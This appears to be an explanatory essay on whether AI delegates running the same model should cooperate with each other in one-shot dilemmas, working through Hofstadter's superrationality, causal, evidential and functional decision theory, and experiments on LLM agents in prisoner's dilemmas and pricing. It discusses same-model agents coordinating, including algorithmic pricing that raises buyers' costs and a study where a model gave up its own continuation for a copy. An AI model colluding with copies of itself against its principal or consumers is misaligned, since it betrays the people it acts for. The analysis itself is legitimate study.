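# Why AI delegates that share a decision procedure need not act alike

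## The case for cooperating with a copy of yourself

An AI delegate is an AI agent that makes choices on behalf of one person or organisation, its principal. People have begun to use delegates to set prices, look for goods and haggle. The agent on the other side of the deal, the counterpart, may also be a delegate with its own principal, and both may run the same model. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company ran among its staff in December 2025. Sixty-nine employees each had an agent to buy and sell their belongings, and in the run that counted, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no human stepped in after trading began.

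Philosophers and game theorists were arguing about how to deal with a copy of oneself long before anyone could build one. Some hold that copies should cooperate even when each cares only about its own side and neither can influence the other. They argue that if my counterpart reasons exactly as I do, it will probably choose whatever I choose, so I should choose what I would like both of us to choose.

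### A price war between two copies

Suppose two online shops sell the same kettle, and each lets an AI delegate set its price. Both delegates run the same model. For one holiday weekend, each must post a price without seeing the other's. It can keep the usual price (cooperate) or undercut (defect). Payoffs are in units of, say, a thousand dollars of profit, with zero set at what each shop earns if both undercut. Keeping the usual price costs a shop 1 and brings the other shop 2, whatever the other shop does. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to this delegate's principal and the second is the payoff to the counterpart's.

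| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **This delegate cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **This delegate defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens by defining the game as one in which a player does best by defecting alone, next best when both cooperate, worse when both defect, and worst by cooperating alone. Here a delegate gets 1 more by defecting, whether its counterpart cooperates (2 instead of 1) or defects (0 instead of −1), and it needs to know only its own principal's payoffs to see that. But if both delegates defect for this reason, each shop gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have had if both had cooperated. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), a machine-learning paper in which two principals each submit a policy to play for them, includes the same game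 with 1 added to every payoff. It likewise separates what an action does for the player from what it does for the other side.

"Cooperate" is a neutral term here, since kettle buyers pay more when the shops cooperate. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports findings that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices.

### Hofstadter's argument

The best-known case for cooperating comes from a magazine column of June 1983, which Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, reprints. Hofstadter had written to twenty friends and offered each a one-off prisoner's dilemma against all nineteen others, for real money. A pair who both cooperated would get $3 each, a pair who both defected $1 each, and a lone defector would take $5 and leave the cooperator nothing. Unanimous cooperation would therefore earn everyone $57, and unanimous defection $19.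 The friends were not to confer, and each was to maximise their own winnings rather than the group's. The answer he hoped for rests on these steps:

1. Every player decides by reasoning alone, and knows that the others do too.
2. Every player faces the same problem, with the same letter, the same payoffs and the same ignorance of what the rest will do.
3. A valid argument compels anyone who follows it, so the same reasoning applied to the same problem ends in the same choice.
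4. Only two outcomes are therefore possible: all cooperate or all defect.
5. Each player prefers $57 to $19, so each should cooperate.

Hofstadter defends the third step with arithmetic. Two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating. He uses the same calculation to answer the objection that the other players' answers might already be sealed in envelopes. Someone who first gets 49, then finds her mistake and writes 39, changes her mind about what the other envelopes contain without thinking that their contents have changed. He thinks a player who reasons her way from defecting to cooperating should revise her guess about the other envelopes in the same way. He calls players superrational if they think like this and count on one another to do so.

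Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, defines the idea for symmetric games, in which swapping the players' positions changes nothing. Superrational players consider only the outcomes in which everyone does the same thing, and pick the one with the highest payoff. For the two shops, those outcomes are (1, 1) and (0, 0), so both delegates keep the usual price. Randomizing does not improve on this, because if both delegates cooperate with probability p, each principal expects 2p − p = p, which is highest when p is 1.

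Hofstadter was disappointed when fourteen of his friends defected and six cooperated, which earned the defectors $43 each and the cooperators $15. Not all the cooperators shared his reasoning. One flipped a coin, and another did not want to be named as a defector in an international journal. This is fair evidence that clever people do not all reason alike and do not decide by reason alone. Two runs of one model seem much more likely to reason alike, which is why the argument is appealing for AI delegates.

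### Three theories of choice

Whether superrational players are being rational depends on what a rational choice is, and the main theories disagree.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best effects and ignores what the act merely indicates. The two delegates cannot affect each other, so the probability q that the counterpart cooperates is the same whatever this delegate does. Cooperating is then worth 2q − 1 and defecting 2q, so the delegate undercuts. Its copy does the same, and both shops get 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperation in a dilemma between psychological twins as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it indicates a good outcome but does not help cause one.

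Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen, taking into account what that act indicates about what others do. If a delegate facing its copy learned that it had kept the usual price, that would be strong evidence that the copy had kept it too. If copies always match, the delegate compares a payoff of 1 for cooperating with 0 for not cooperating, so it cooperates.

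Functional decision theory (FDT) is a newer proposal. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that may be running in several places at once. The agent asks which output of that function would lead to the best result. Two copies of an agent are like two working calculators doing the same sum on opposite sides of the globe. An FDT agent therefore compares both copies cooperating with both defecting, and cooperates because that gives the better result.

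FDT differs from EDT over other kinds of correlation. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an imaginary world in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. A plain EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion isn't computing anyone's decision. FDT also covers partial similarity between agents. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), an FDT agent whose decisions are 80 per cent correlated with the other player's expects that player to cooperate with probability 0.8 if it cooperates itself. It defects against a CDT agent. There is still no complete account of how one copy's output can depend on another's without a physical cause between them. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats the twin's policy as a logical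 consequence of the agent's own, but concedes that this requires something like a formal theory of logical causality.

### How strong the link must be

Real copies may not match every time, so an EDT agent needs to know how much matching is enough. Let cooperation cost a delegate's own principal c and bring the other principal b. Write P(C | C) for the probability that the counterpart cooperates if this delegate does, and P(C | D) for the probability that it cooperates if this delegate defects. The expected payoffs are:

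- cooperate: P(C | C) × (b − c) + [1 − P(C | C)] × (−c) = b × P(C | C) − c
- defect: P(C | D) × b + [1 − P(C | D)] × 0 = b × P(C | D)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves b × [P(C | C) − P(C | D)] − c. The difference in the square brackets is the evidential link, r. An EDT agent that cares only about its own principal's payoff should therefore cooperate exactly when

r × b > c.

For the two shops b is 2 and c is 1, so r must exceed one half. With perfect copies r is 1, and the delegate expects to gain 1 by cooperating. If the copies match 80 per cent of the time whichever way this delegate chooses, r is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the expected gain falls to 0.2. At r = 0, cooperating loses 1.

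Two delegates can agree often without a high r. If each cooperates nine times in ten, independently of the other, they will agree 82 per cent of the time. Each one's chance of cooperating is 0.9 whatever the other does, so r is zero and an EDT agent should defect.

The philosopher David Lewis had found an equivalent threshold decades earlier in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), which argues that a prisoner facing a replica is in the same position as a player in Newcomb's problem. That player may take or leave a visible thousand dollars, and a second box holds a million only if a predictor expected the player to leave the thousand. In the prisoner's dilemma, the replica takes the predictor's place. Lewis averaged the probability that the replica matches the agent if the agent cooperates and the probability that it matches if the agent defects. He showed that cooperating has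 the higher expected value once this average exceeds (1 + c/b)/2. With a thousand at stake against a million, the threshold is 0.5005, so even a very poor replica is enough. For the two shops, it is 0.75. The ratio of cost to benefit therefore matters as much as the likeness of the copies, and a copy accurate enough for Lewis's prisoners could be far too inaccurate for a price war.

### Whether a correlation is a reason to act

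Lewis himself thought it rational to defect, however alike the two prisoners are and however certain they may be of deciding alike, because neither prisoner's choice affects whether the other betrays him. In the kettle case, the delegate's choice may be evidence of the counterpart's price, but it does not change that price. If the delegate keeps its own price up, its principal ends the weekend with 1 less than it could have had. A causal theorist would say that such a delegate makes the same mistake as the person in the lesion story who gives up harmless smoking: it gives up a benefit to get evidence of a good outcome that it does nothing to bring about.

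Evidential theorists usually reply that pairs of copies that take the correlation into account earn 1 each, while pairs that ignore it earn nothing. Causal theorists answer that some situations reward irrationality. They can even accept that it is wise to develop, in advance, a disposition to pass up the extra money, while maintaining that passing it up is still a mistake at the time of the choice.

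Leslie (1991) makes the evidential case differently. He imagines an exact double in another half of the universe, who must throw a stone if he does. Leslie calls what he does to the far half "quasi-causing". He grants that it is not true causation, but says it serves just as well for getting things done. If he wants a bird killed over there, he need only throw a stone appropriately here. This argument is hard to dismiss for perfect copies, because no delegate facing one ever collects the extra 1 that the causal theorist says is available. It is weaker when the match is less exact. With a copy that matches three times in four, some defectors do collect 2.

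The dispute remains open, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the prisoner's dilemma, revised in October 2025, reports that people are still committed to each view. The following sections assume the evidential view for the sake of argument, because if the causal view is right, the argument fails even for perfect copies and there is little left to ask about imperfect ones. Even on the evidential view, it has to be shown that r is high enough between actual delegates, which act for different principals.

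### The same problem, as well as the same reasoner

The premise to test is the second step of Hofstadter's argument, that the same reasoning yields the same choice. This holds only if the problem is also the same. Hofstadter could assume it was, because he sent out twenty copies of one letter. Other versions of the argument carry the same condition. To predict himself, Lewis would make a replica and put it "in a replica of my predicament". Yudkowsky and Soares deny that one function could give different outputs "on the same input". Fourny requires a symmetric game, which rules out shops with unequal payoffs.

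A delegate's decision procedure is a function, f, that turns its input into a choice. The input is everything the delegate receives in one case: its instructions, its private facts, and its principal's payoffs. Two delegates that share f and receive inputs x and y choose f(x) and f(y). If x and y are identical and f is deterministic, the choices must match. If x and y differ, the choices may or may not match. Hofstadter's schoolgirl and schoolboy both know long division, but if she divides 507 by 13 and he divides 512 by 16, she will get 39 and he will get 32.

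Delegates usually get different letters. In Anthropic's market, one employee wanted to seem nice, not like a haggler, while another told his agent to lowball at first. The same model worked from both sets of instructions. Different inputs need not produce different results, and Anthropic found no statistically significant effect of aggressive instructions on sales, or on sale prices after controlling for asking prices. But *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a case where different inputs can prevent a trade. A seller's agent and a buyer's agent follow the same fairness rule, but each applies it to its own estimate of what the good is worth to the buyer, based on a different signal.

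## What identical models share, and when their actions correlate

A language model does not always give the same answer to the same prompt, so the function f needs one more ingredient before it can describe real delegates. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, turn a prompt into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats. If this delegate receives input x and its counterpart receives input y, their actions are

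- this delegate: f(x, u)
- the counterpart: f(y, v)

where u and v stand for the random draws. Running the same model gives both delegates the same f. It does not make x equal to y, or u equal to v.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) makes a similar division for agents too far apart to communicate. Each agent's action depends on its type, which covers its private values and its situation. AI agents can have even more in common. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) warns against assuming that their decisions are independent, since they "may literally use the same module for making decisions". The warning is fair, but two runs of one module can still be independent from a delegate's point of view, depending on what the delegate already knows about the module.

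### Which kinds of sameness count

The blog post *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* distinguishes six things people may mean when they call two AIs "the same". These enter the function-and-input model at different points.

| What two delegates share | Where it enters | Bearing on matching choices |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | f | Identical weights give one function; two fine-tuned versions of a base model are two functions |
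| Context | x and y | The more text they share, the closer the inputs |
| Activations (internal state while reading) | f together with x and y | Nothing beyond shared weights and a shared opening of the text |
| Memory | x and y | Works like context, but may also let one delegate read about the other |
| Reward | The training that produced f | Can give common goals, which need not mean common choices |
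| Role in training | The training that produced f | Choices may match within a role and differ between roles |

Activations depend on the order of the text as well as its content. A standard transformer processes text from left to right, so two runs share activations only until their prompts first differ. If two kettle delegates' prompts both open with the marketplace rules, the delegates share activations up to the first difference in their principals' instructions. If the instructions come first, the delegates share almost none, even though the rules are identical.

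Reward can vary independently of everything else in the table. In one of the post's hypothetical examples, Claude and GPT take turns at one task and learn from a single score, so two models share one reward. In another, one model plays red, blue and green in a game, and each colour's moves earn only that colour's reward. Rival shops' delegates look more like the coloured players, because they share weights but nothing in those weights makes one shop's profit count for the other.

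One of the post's authors is unsure how much a shared role in training matters. It could matter a good deal in a sale, because a model that practised selling for one kind of reward and buying for another may have learned two separate habits. How it acts as a seller would then be weak evidence of how it acts as a buyer.

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, varied some of these kinds of sameness separately. They put models in a simulated economy where each had to earn credits to pay its own running costs, and asked each to choose between packages that set the work and pay for itself and another model. The prompt described the other model as having the same or different weights and the same or different context. Two more descriptions presented it as a duplicate of the chooser's whole context, and differed only in calling it a "continuation"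 or a "fork".

GPT Sol 5.6 often accepted its own shutdown to give a continuation 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork. A delegate interested only in how well its counterpart matches it would treat the two alike. The chooser also reads in the sample prompt that the other model will not receive the allocation question, so there is no second decision that its own choice could be evidence about. Generosity towards a copy in this setting is therefore poor evidence of superrational reasoning.

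### A known response is no news

Suppose this delegate knows that the model cooperates seven times in ten when given the counterpart's input, y. Then the counterpart cooperates with probability 0.7 whether this delegate cooperates or defects. The evidential link r is zero, so r × b cannot exceed c and the delegate should defect.

Although the two delegates have the same weights, the argument for cooperating depends on the delegate not knowing what those weights do. If it cooperates, that is some evidence that the model tends to cooperate, and therefore some evidence that the model will also cooperate on y, the other delegate's input. A delegate that already knows the model's response to y learns nothing more about that response from its own choice.

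The same reasoning gives a formula. Let p(x) and p(y) be the model's probabilities of cooperating on the two inputs. For any one version of f, the delegates both cooperate with probability p(x) × p(y), as long as their random draws are independent. Averaging over all the versions of f that this delegate thinks possible gives

r = Cov[p(x), p(y)] / [m × (1 − m)],

where m is the average of p(x). The covariance on top is positive if the versions that cooperate more on x also tend to cooperate more on y. It is zero if the delegate knows p(y), because a known number does not vary with anything. (If both delegates used the same random seed, their draws would match too, and that could create a link even with f known. Delegates that different firms run separately have no obvious reason to share a seed.)

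Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, reach the same structure from the theory of learning agents. Each of their agents holds beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself. In their repeated games, every hypothesis specifies how each player behaves, and the players choose independently under any one hypothesis. An agent's action is evidence about the other players only because it shifts the agent's beliefs about which hypothesis is true. The paper calls this dependence informational rather than causal.

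Meulemans and colleagues measure similarity by the mutual information between an agent's own policy and its environment, or how much learning one would tell the agent about the other. By this measure, an agent that is already certain of both has zero similarity to its environment, even if that environment contains an exact copy of it. They also prove that when an agent's beliefs about itself and its environment are independent, its best responses are the same as those of an agent that treats itself as separate from the world, so it defects in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

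The counterpart in Newcomb's problem is a version where the second box is made of glass. An evidential agent leaves the thousand dollars when she can't see into the second box. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she takes both boxes once she can see the million, because leaving the thousand no longer gives her evidence that the million is there.

### Two different inputs

To see how r can vary while the weights stay the same, suppose the two kettle shops' delegates run one model with sampling switched off, so each input always gets the same response. The payoffs are as before. One owner wrote a curt prompt and the other a rambling one, and this delegate does not know how the model responds to either. The table shows three sets of beliefs about the four possible pairs of responses. In each pair, the first letter is the response to this delegate's prompt and the second is the response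 to the counterpart's.

| | Strong link | Weak link | No link |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| DD | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| CD | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| DC | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Counterpart cooperates if this delegate does | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Counterpart cooperates if this delegate defects | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| r | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Expected gain from cooperating | 0.2 | −0.6 | −1 |
| Better choice | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

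In the first column, this delegate cooperates in the CC and CD cases, which together have probability 0.5. The counterpart also cooperates in CC, which has probability 0.4, or 80 per cent of that total. If this delegate defects, the counterpart cooperates only in DC, which has probability 0.1 out of 0.5, or 20 per cent. The difference is 0.6, just above the threshold of one half. Moving 0.2 of probability from the matching pairs to the mismatched ones is enough to reverse the decision. Treutlein computes conditional probabilities from a two-by-two table in the same way. He also proves that if players' actions are uncorrelated, the superrational solutions reduce to ordinary Nash equilibria, in which nobody gains by changing their own action alone.

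One simple way to get these numbers is to suppose the delegate thinks that, with probability s, the model treats the two prompts as the same problem and gives the same answer to both, with C and D equally likely. Otherwise, its two answers are independent, and each is equally likely to be C or D. Then r equals s, and the three columns correspond to s = 0.6, 0.2 and 0. On this reading, the delegate needs to be more than 50 per cent confident that the model treats the two prompts as the same problem.

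The delegate may also doubt that the counterpart runs the same model. Treutlein divides agents into those that share the decision procedure and those whose choices are independent, and gives weight only to the first group's response. If the delegate is 80 per cent sure that the counterpart shares its procedure, and r would be 0.6 if it did, the overall link is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is just too low to justify cooperating, so the delegate should defect.

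The link can also be stronger in one direction than in the other. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for CC, 0.2 for DD, 0.3 for DC and zero for CD. This delegate's cooperation then raises the counterpart's chance of cooperating from 0.6 to 1, so r is 0.4. The counterpart's cooperation raises this delegate's chance from 0 to 0.625. With the same beliefs and payoffs, an evidential reasoner in this delegate's position should defect, while one in the counterpart's position should cooperate.

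### The same prompt, sampled twice

Identical prompts don't guarantee correlated actions either. Suppose both delegates receive the same text but sample their answers independently. If one delegate knows the rate θ at which the model cooperates on this prompt, then r is zero whatever θ is, as before.

If the delegate has no idea of the rate θ, it might consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability that both delegates cooperate is then the average of θ², which is 1/3, and the probability that this one cooperates is 1/2. If this delegate cooperates, its counterpart cooperates with probability (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3. If this delegate defects, the probability is (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3, since the average of θ(1 − θ) is 1/6. So r is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. This is below one half, so cooperating loses a third of a unit on average.

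Testing the model weakens the link further. If this delegate starts from the same uniform belief and then sees n earlier runs of the model on that prompt, r becomes 1/(n + 3), whichever way the runs came out. One run lowers it to 1/4, and ten lower it to 1/13. The ease of copying that makes two delegates alike also lets anyone with access to the model and the prompt run it a thousand times. With independent sampling, that lowers r to about 0.001 and leaves almost no evidential reason to cooperate.

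Sampling does not always defeat the argument. If the delegate thinks the model cooperates either 95 or 5 per cent of the time, and considers the two equally likely, r is 0.81 and it should cooperate. The delegate needs to believe that the model is consistent without knowing whether it usually cooperates or usually defects. Turning sampling off and using identical prompts gives the case of perfect copies, although hardware effects can make a model's internal state differ slightly between runs on the same text.

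Some evidence suggests that models are consistent. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave coordination games to people and to language models. The models' actions were very similar even at baseline, and they were extremely good at settling on the same action. They were worse than people at keeping their actions different when the game rewarded it. This makes high rates of agreement between delegates plausible, but it does not establish a high r, because if models reliably pick one particular action, a well-informed delegate may already know which one.

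### When a delegate can predict itself

If two delegates receive the same input y and the model does not sample, a delegate that knows the model's response to y also knows its own choice. To ask what its counterpart would do if the delegate itself chose differently, it must condition on an event with probability zero, which ordinary probability theory does not define. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against evidential decision theory (EDT), because an agent in Newcomb's problem who is certain that she will take both boxes cannot evaluate taking one, so she takes both.

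Treutlein, building on work by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, avoids zero probabilities by first giving every action a small positive probability, then letting the probabilities of the unlikely actions shrink towards zero. In one example, all of the shrinking probability goes to everyone defecting together and none to a lone defection, so cooperation remains the best choice in the limit.

Whether the leftover probability belongs there depends on why a delegate might defect. Suppose two delegates with the same prompt sample independently, and one of them is 99 per cent sure that their model is a cooperator and 1 per cent sure that it always defects. A cooperator may also occasionally defect because of an unlucky draw. If it does so once in a thousand runs, a defection probably means that the model is a defector, and r is about 0.91. If it does so once in ten, a defection is probably just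 an unlucky draw, and r is about 0.08. The delegate should cooperate only in the first case, even though it is equally confident about its model in both.

Introspection might have a similar effect to trial runs. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* examines the "tickle" defence of EDT, which holds that a sophisticated agent can break the correlation between acts and states of the world by examining its own beliefs and desires. Huttegger argues only that this works for some adequate models of deliberation. If delegates could do this, EDT would tell them to defect, as CDT does. How accurately a language model can predict its own choice by introspection has to be tested, and may vary from model to model.

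### The reply that copies compute one function

A functional decision theorist would say that the focus on evidence is mistaken. Levinstein and Soares argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that copies match for logical rather than causal reasons, so an agent that controls the output of its own algorithm also controls the output of its twin's.

This answers the problem of known responses when the inputs are identical. An FDT agent in the glass-box version of Newcomb's problem leaves the thousand dollars even though it can see the million. It can handle independent sampling similarly, by treating the function's output as a rate of cooperation that both copies will follow. Each shop's expected profit is highest when that shared rate is 1, so the agent cooperates however many trial runs it has seen. But the agent must reason about what would follow if a function gave an output that it logically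 cannot give. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

The reply is much weaker when the inputs differ, as FDT's formula shows. An FDT agent with observations x considers what would happen if FDT(x) had a different value. If it observes y instead, it considers a different variable, FDT(y). The agent's model of the world is also an input to the function, so two delegates with different beliefs evaluate different outputs even if their payoffs are the same. Sharing the function does not by itself tie FDT(x) to FDT(y). The agent also needs a map of which outputs depend on which, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe working out such maps as perhaps the largest open problem in their theory.

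The blog post *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* describes a decision theory as a huge table that pairs situations with actions. Real agents can only approximate the ideal table, and two agents that approximate it differently have different tables, so neither one's choice determines the other's. The post concludes that a version of the theory based on logical causation defects against a merely similar agent, while an evidential version can still cooperate if the correlation is high enough. Delegates with identical weights avoid part of this objection because they approximate the table in the same way. But one principal may pay for more reasoning time than the other, and even with equal budgets the two delegates may be in different situations, and so use different rows of the table.

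A comment under the post replies that the post takes the rules about logical variables too seriously. It says these variables are practical devices for modelling the world, and different agents may draw them differently. That seems right, and it means two different inputs can still be alike in every way that matters. If one child has to divide 507 by 13 and another has to divide 1,014 by 26, and both simplify first, they do the same sum and get 39. In the same way, a model might reduce two prompts to a single payoff table before it chooses, ignoring the shops' names and their owners' prose styles. An FDT agent could then treat the two choices as one output.

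But the agent has to know that the model ignores those details. If the agent is only fairly sure, it needs to estimate the probability that the two prompts amount to the same problem, which is s in the kettle example. And if one owner has added "don't let them undercut us", the model may well treat that line as part of the problem.

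## How instructions and private information lead identical models apart

A useful delegate has to treat some lines of its prompt as part of the decision problem, because its principal wrote them to change what it does. Suppose the owner of one kettle shop writes "reach a fair outcome with the other shop" and the owner of the other writes "get me the most". A model that obeys both may keep the usual price for the first owner and undercut it for the second. The first shop then gets −1 and the second gets 2. Both delegates worked correctly, applying the same function to different inputs.

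Sharing a model can even leave the shop that asked for fairness worse off. Its rival's delegate can run the model on a prompt that asks for fairness to see whether it cooperates. If it does, the rival's delegate knows that undercutting will earn 2 and keeping the price only 1. Meanwhile, the fair delegate may take its own willingness to cooperate as a sign that its counterpart is willing too. That would be a mistake if it is cooperating only because of a line in its prompt that its counterpart may not have. Suppose the model always follows instructions, and the fair delegate assigns probability w to the other owner having asked for fairness too. The counterpart then cooperates with probability w whatever the fair delegate does, so the evidential link r is zero even if w is 0.99.

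A delegate told to "get me the most" will not necessarily undercut the other. If both owners give that instruction, the delegates are in the position of Hofstadter's friends, who were each supposed to maximise their own winnings, and a delegate that accepts the evidential argument may conclude that it gets the most by cooperating. That conclusion doesn't follow if one owner asks for fairness instead, because the fair delegate will cooperate anyway, so the other delegate's choice is no evidence of what the fair one will do.

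### Goals, tactics, tone and layout

Prompts can differ in many ways without changing the goal. A principal may ask for a friendly tone, suggest a bargaining tactic or set out the same request as a list. These differences can also affect what delegates do, so two principals who want the same thing can't rely on their delegates to treat their prompts as the same problem.

Tone made little difference in the staff market that Anthropic ran, where buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less. The agents could follow requests about style. When one employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, the agent haggled in character. However, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found that warmth was strongly associated with reaching deals in the transcripts of a larger, international negotiation tournament. Walsh, writing about the tournament for MIT Sloan, adds that aggressive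 agents sometimes got strong terms when they reached a deal, but ended in deadlock more often.

Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), had people write a "strategic playbook" for an AI agent that would bargain over a used Toyota. Every seller could instead trade the car in for $18,000, and every buyer could instead buy from a dealer for $22,000. Everyone's bonus rose with the share of the $4,000 difference that their agents won. Everyone therefore had the same goal, but numerical summaries of the prompts' text still explained 63 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and the writers' personal characteristics explained about 17 per cent. *Agentic Interactions* concludes that who designs an agent matters as much as shared information or code, and often more.

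A prompt's layout can greatly change how a model acts, though it ought to matter least. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. Every prompt described a strategic agent that aims to maximise its payoff, but the description was laid out as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often if both had the list than if both had the prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek v3.2.

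Ye and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 play an opponent that always cooperates. It earned 2 points a round more with the table than with the prose. Against such an opponent, a player earns 3 points a round by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so 2 is the largest gap possible. The model must have defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with the prose, although the instructions were to maximise its payoff in both cases. The researchers never paired different layouts, but these results suggest that a delegate given the table could exploit a copy given the prose, at least until the copy began to retaliate.

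A delegate therefore can't tell by reading two prompts whether its model will treat them as the same problem. It could run the model on both, but then it would know the counterpart's response, and r would be zero. Testing other pairs of prompts is more promising, because that could show how consistent the model is without revealing its answer in this case.

### Personas and units of payment

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh et al., 2026) reports the largest experiment on identical models with different instructions. Each of five models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against itself, for 10,000 games in all. The prompt described the players as suspects under interrogation who should keep their penalties low. It also gave each player a one-line persona, "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", without revealing the other player's. The experiment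 covered all four pairings of personas, five languages and ten payoff scales.

Changing the scale means multiplying every penalty by the same number, here between 0.01 and 1,000, like listing the kettle shops' profits in dollars instead of thousands of dollars. The incentives stay the same, so an agent that cares only about the payoffs should not change its behaviour. The table shows how much each model's behaviour did change, and how the scale affected its response to the personas.

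| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across scales | Effect of cooperative persona, all penalties 1 or less | Effect of cooperative persona, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37%, 45% | −22 points | +21 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44%, 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68%, 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40%, 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27%, 91% | −44 | −30 |

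When the penalties were small, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. Qwen and Grok also did so when the penalties were larger. Over the whole experiment, Qwen cooperated 7 per cent of the time when called cooperative and 80 per cent when called selfish. Han and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the story is ambiguous, because a cooperative suspect might cooperate with his partner or with the police.

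An ambiguity like this can make the evidential link negative. Suppose a delegate has the cooperative persona, knows that its counterpart has the selfish one, and thinks the model is equally likely to behave like Qwen or like Qwen's mirror image, with the two rates swapped. If the delegate cooperates, the model is probably the mirror image, which defects when the prompt calls it selfish. The covariance formula for r gives about −0.54, so cooperating is evidence that the counterpart will defect.

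Both copies in every pair saw the same scale and language, so the experiment did not test what happens when two owners list their payoffs in different units. The comparison between languages is also imperfect, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the agent to maximise a reward. Even with scale and language matched, only 31.9 per cent of pairs finished with equal payoffs, including pairs from a sixth model run on the same design. Copies that make the same choice in every round must receive equal payoffs, so in at least two thirds of the pairs the copies chose differently at least once. Half of the pairs had mixed personas, and random sampling may account for some of the differences in the other half.

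Some models hardly respond to personas. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 characters, from a trusting student to a vengeful young man, and had four small open models play each one in a 15-round game like the prisoner's dilemma. Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral 3, cooperated in every round of most sessions. Two delegates running the same one of these models would usually act alike even if their owners wrote very different prompts. But a delegate that knows the other will probably cooperate anyway has no evidential reason to cooperate in return.

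### Models told that they faced themselves

The prompts in the experiments above did not present the other player as a copy. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) varied both whether the prompts did so and what instructions they gave. In its public goods game, two players each receive 10 points a round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and the players split it equally. For each point contributed, the contributor loses 0.2 and the other player gains 0.8. In a single round, an evidential reasoner should therefore contribute if r exceeds 0.25.

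In the first study, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3, over 20 rounds. Each model received an instruction to prioritise collective welfare, an instruction to prioritise its own payoff, or neither. The prompts also described the opponent either as "another AI agent" or, falsely, as the model itself. When both players had the selfish instruction, the false description raised average contributions by 2.0 to 3.3 points a round, depending on the model. When both had the collective instruction, it lowered them by 0.4 to 2.8 points.

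Hofstadter's argument would predict the rise among selfish players but not the fall among collective ones. A player that cares about the total should contribute everything, whoever the opponent is. Long and Teplica suggest that the collective players may have been wary of an opponent as capable as themselves.

Neither effect was robust to a change of wording. In a second study, the researchers rephrased the prompts, stopped reminding the models whom they were playing and no longer asked for their reasoning. GPT-4o's increase in selfish pairs fell from 3.0 points to 0.1. A third study used four real copies of one model, all with the same instruction. With the collective instruction, Sonnet 4 gave up to 2.5 points more when told it was playing against itself, whereas it had given less in the first study. With the selfish instruction, Qwen3 gave more, Llama 4 gave less, and the other two models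 did not change significantly.

These studies compare average contributions, which don't show whether one copy's choice predicts another's. The models also saw the results of each round, so they could respond to earlier contributions without any superrational reasoning. The studies do show that the effect of telling a model "you are playing yourself" depends on the rest of its input.

### When each shop knows only its own cost

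Even if both owners wrote the same instructions, their delegates would have different information. In the example so far, keeping the usual price costs each shop 1. In practice, the cost would depend on things a rival can't see. A shop with a warehouse full of unsold kettles gives up more by not undercutting than one that has nearly sold out.

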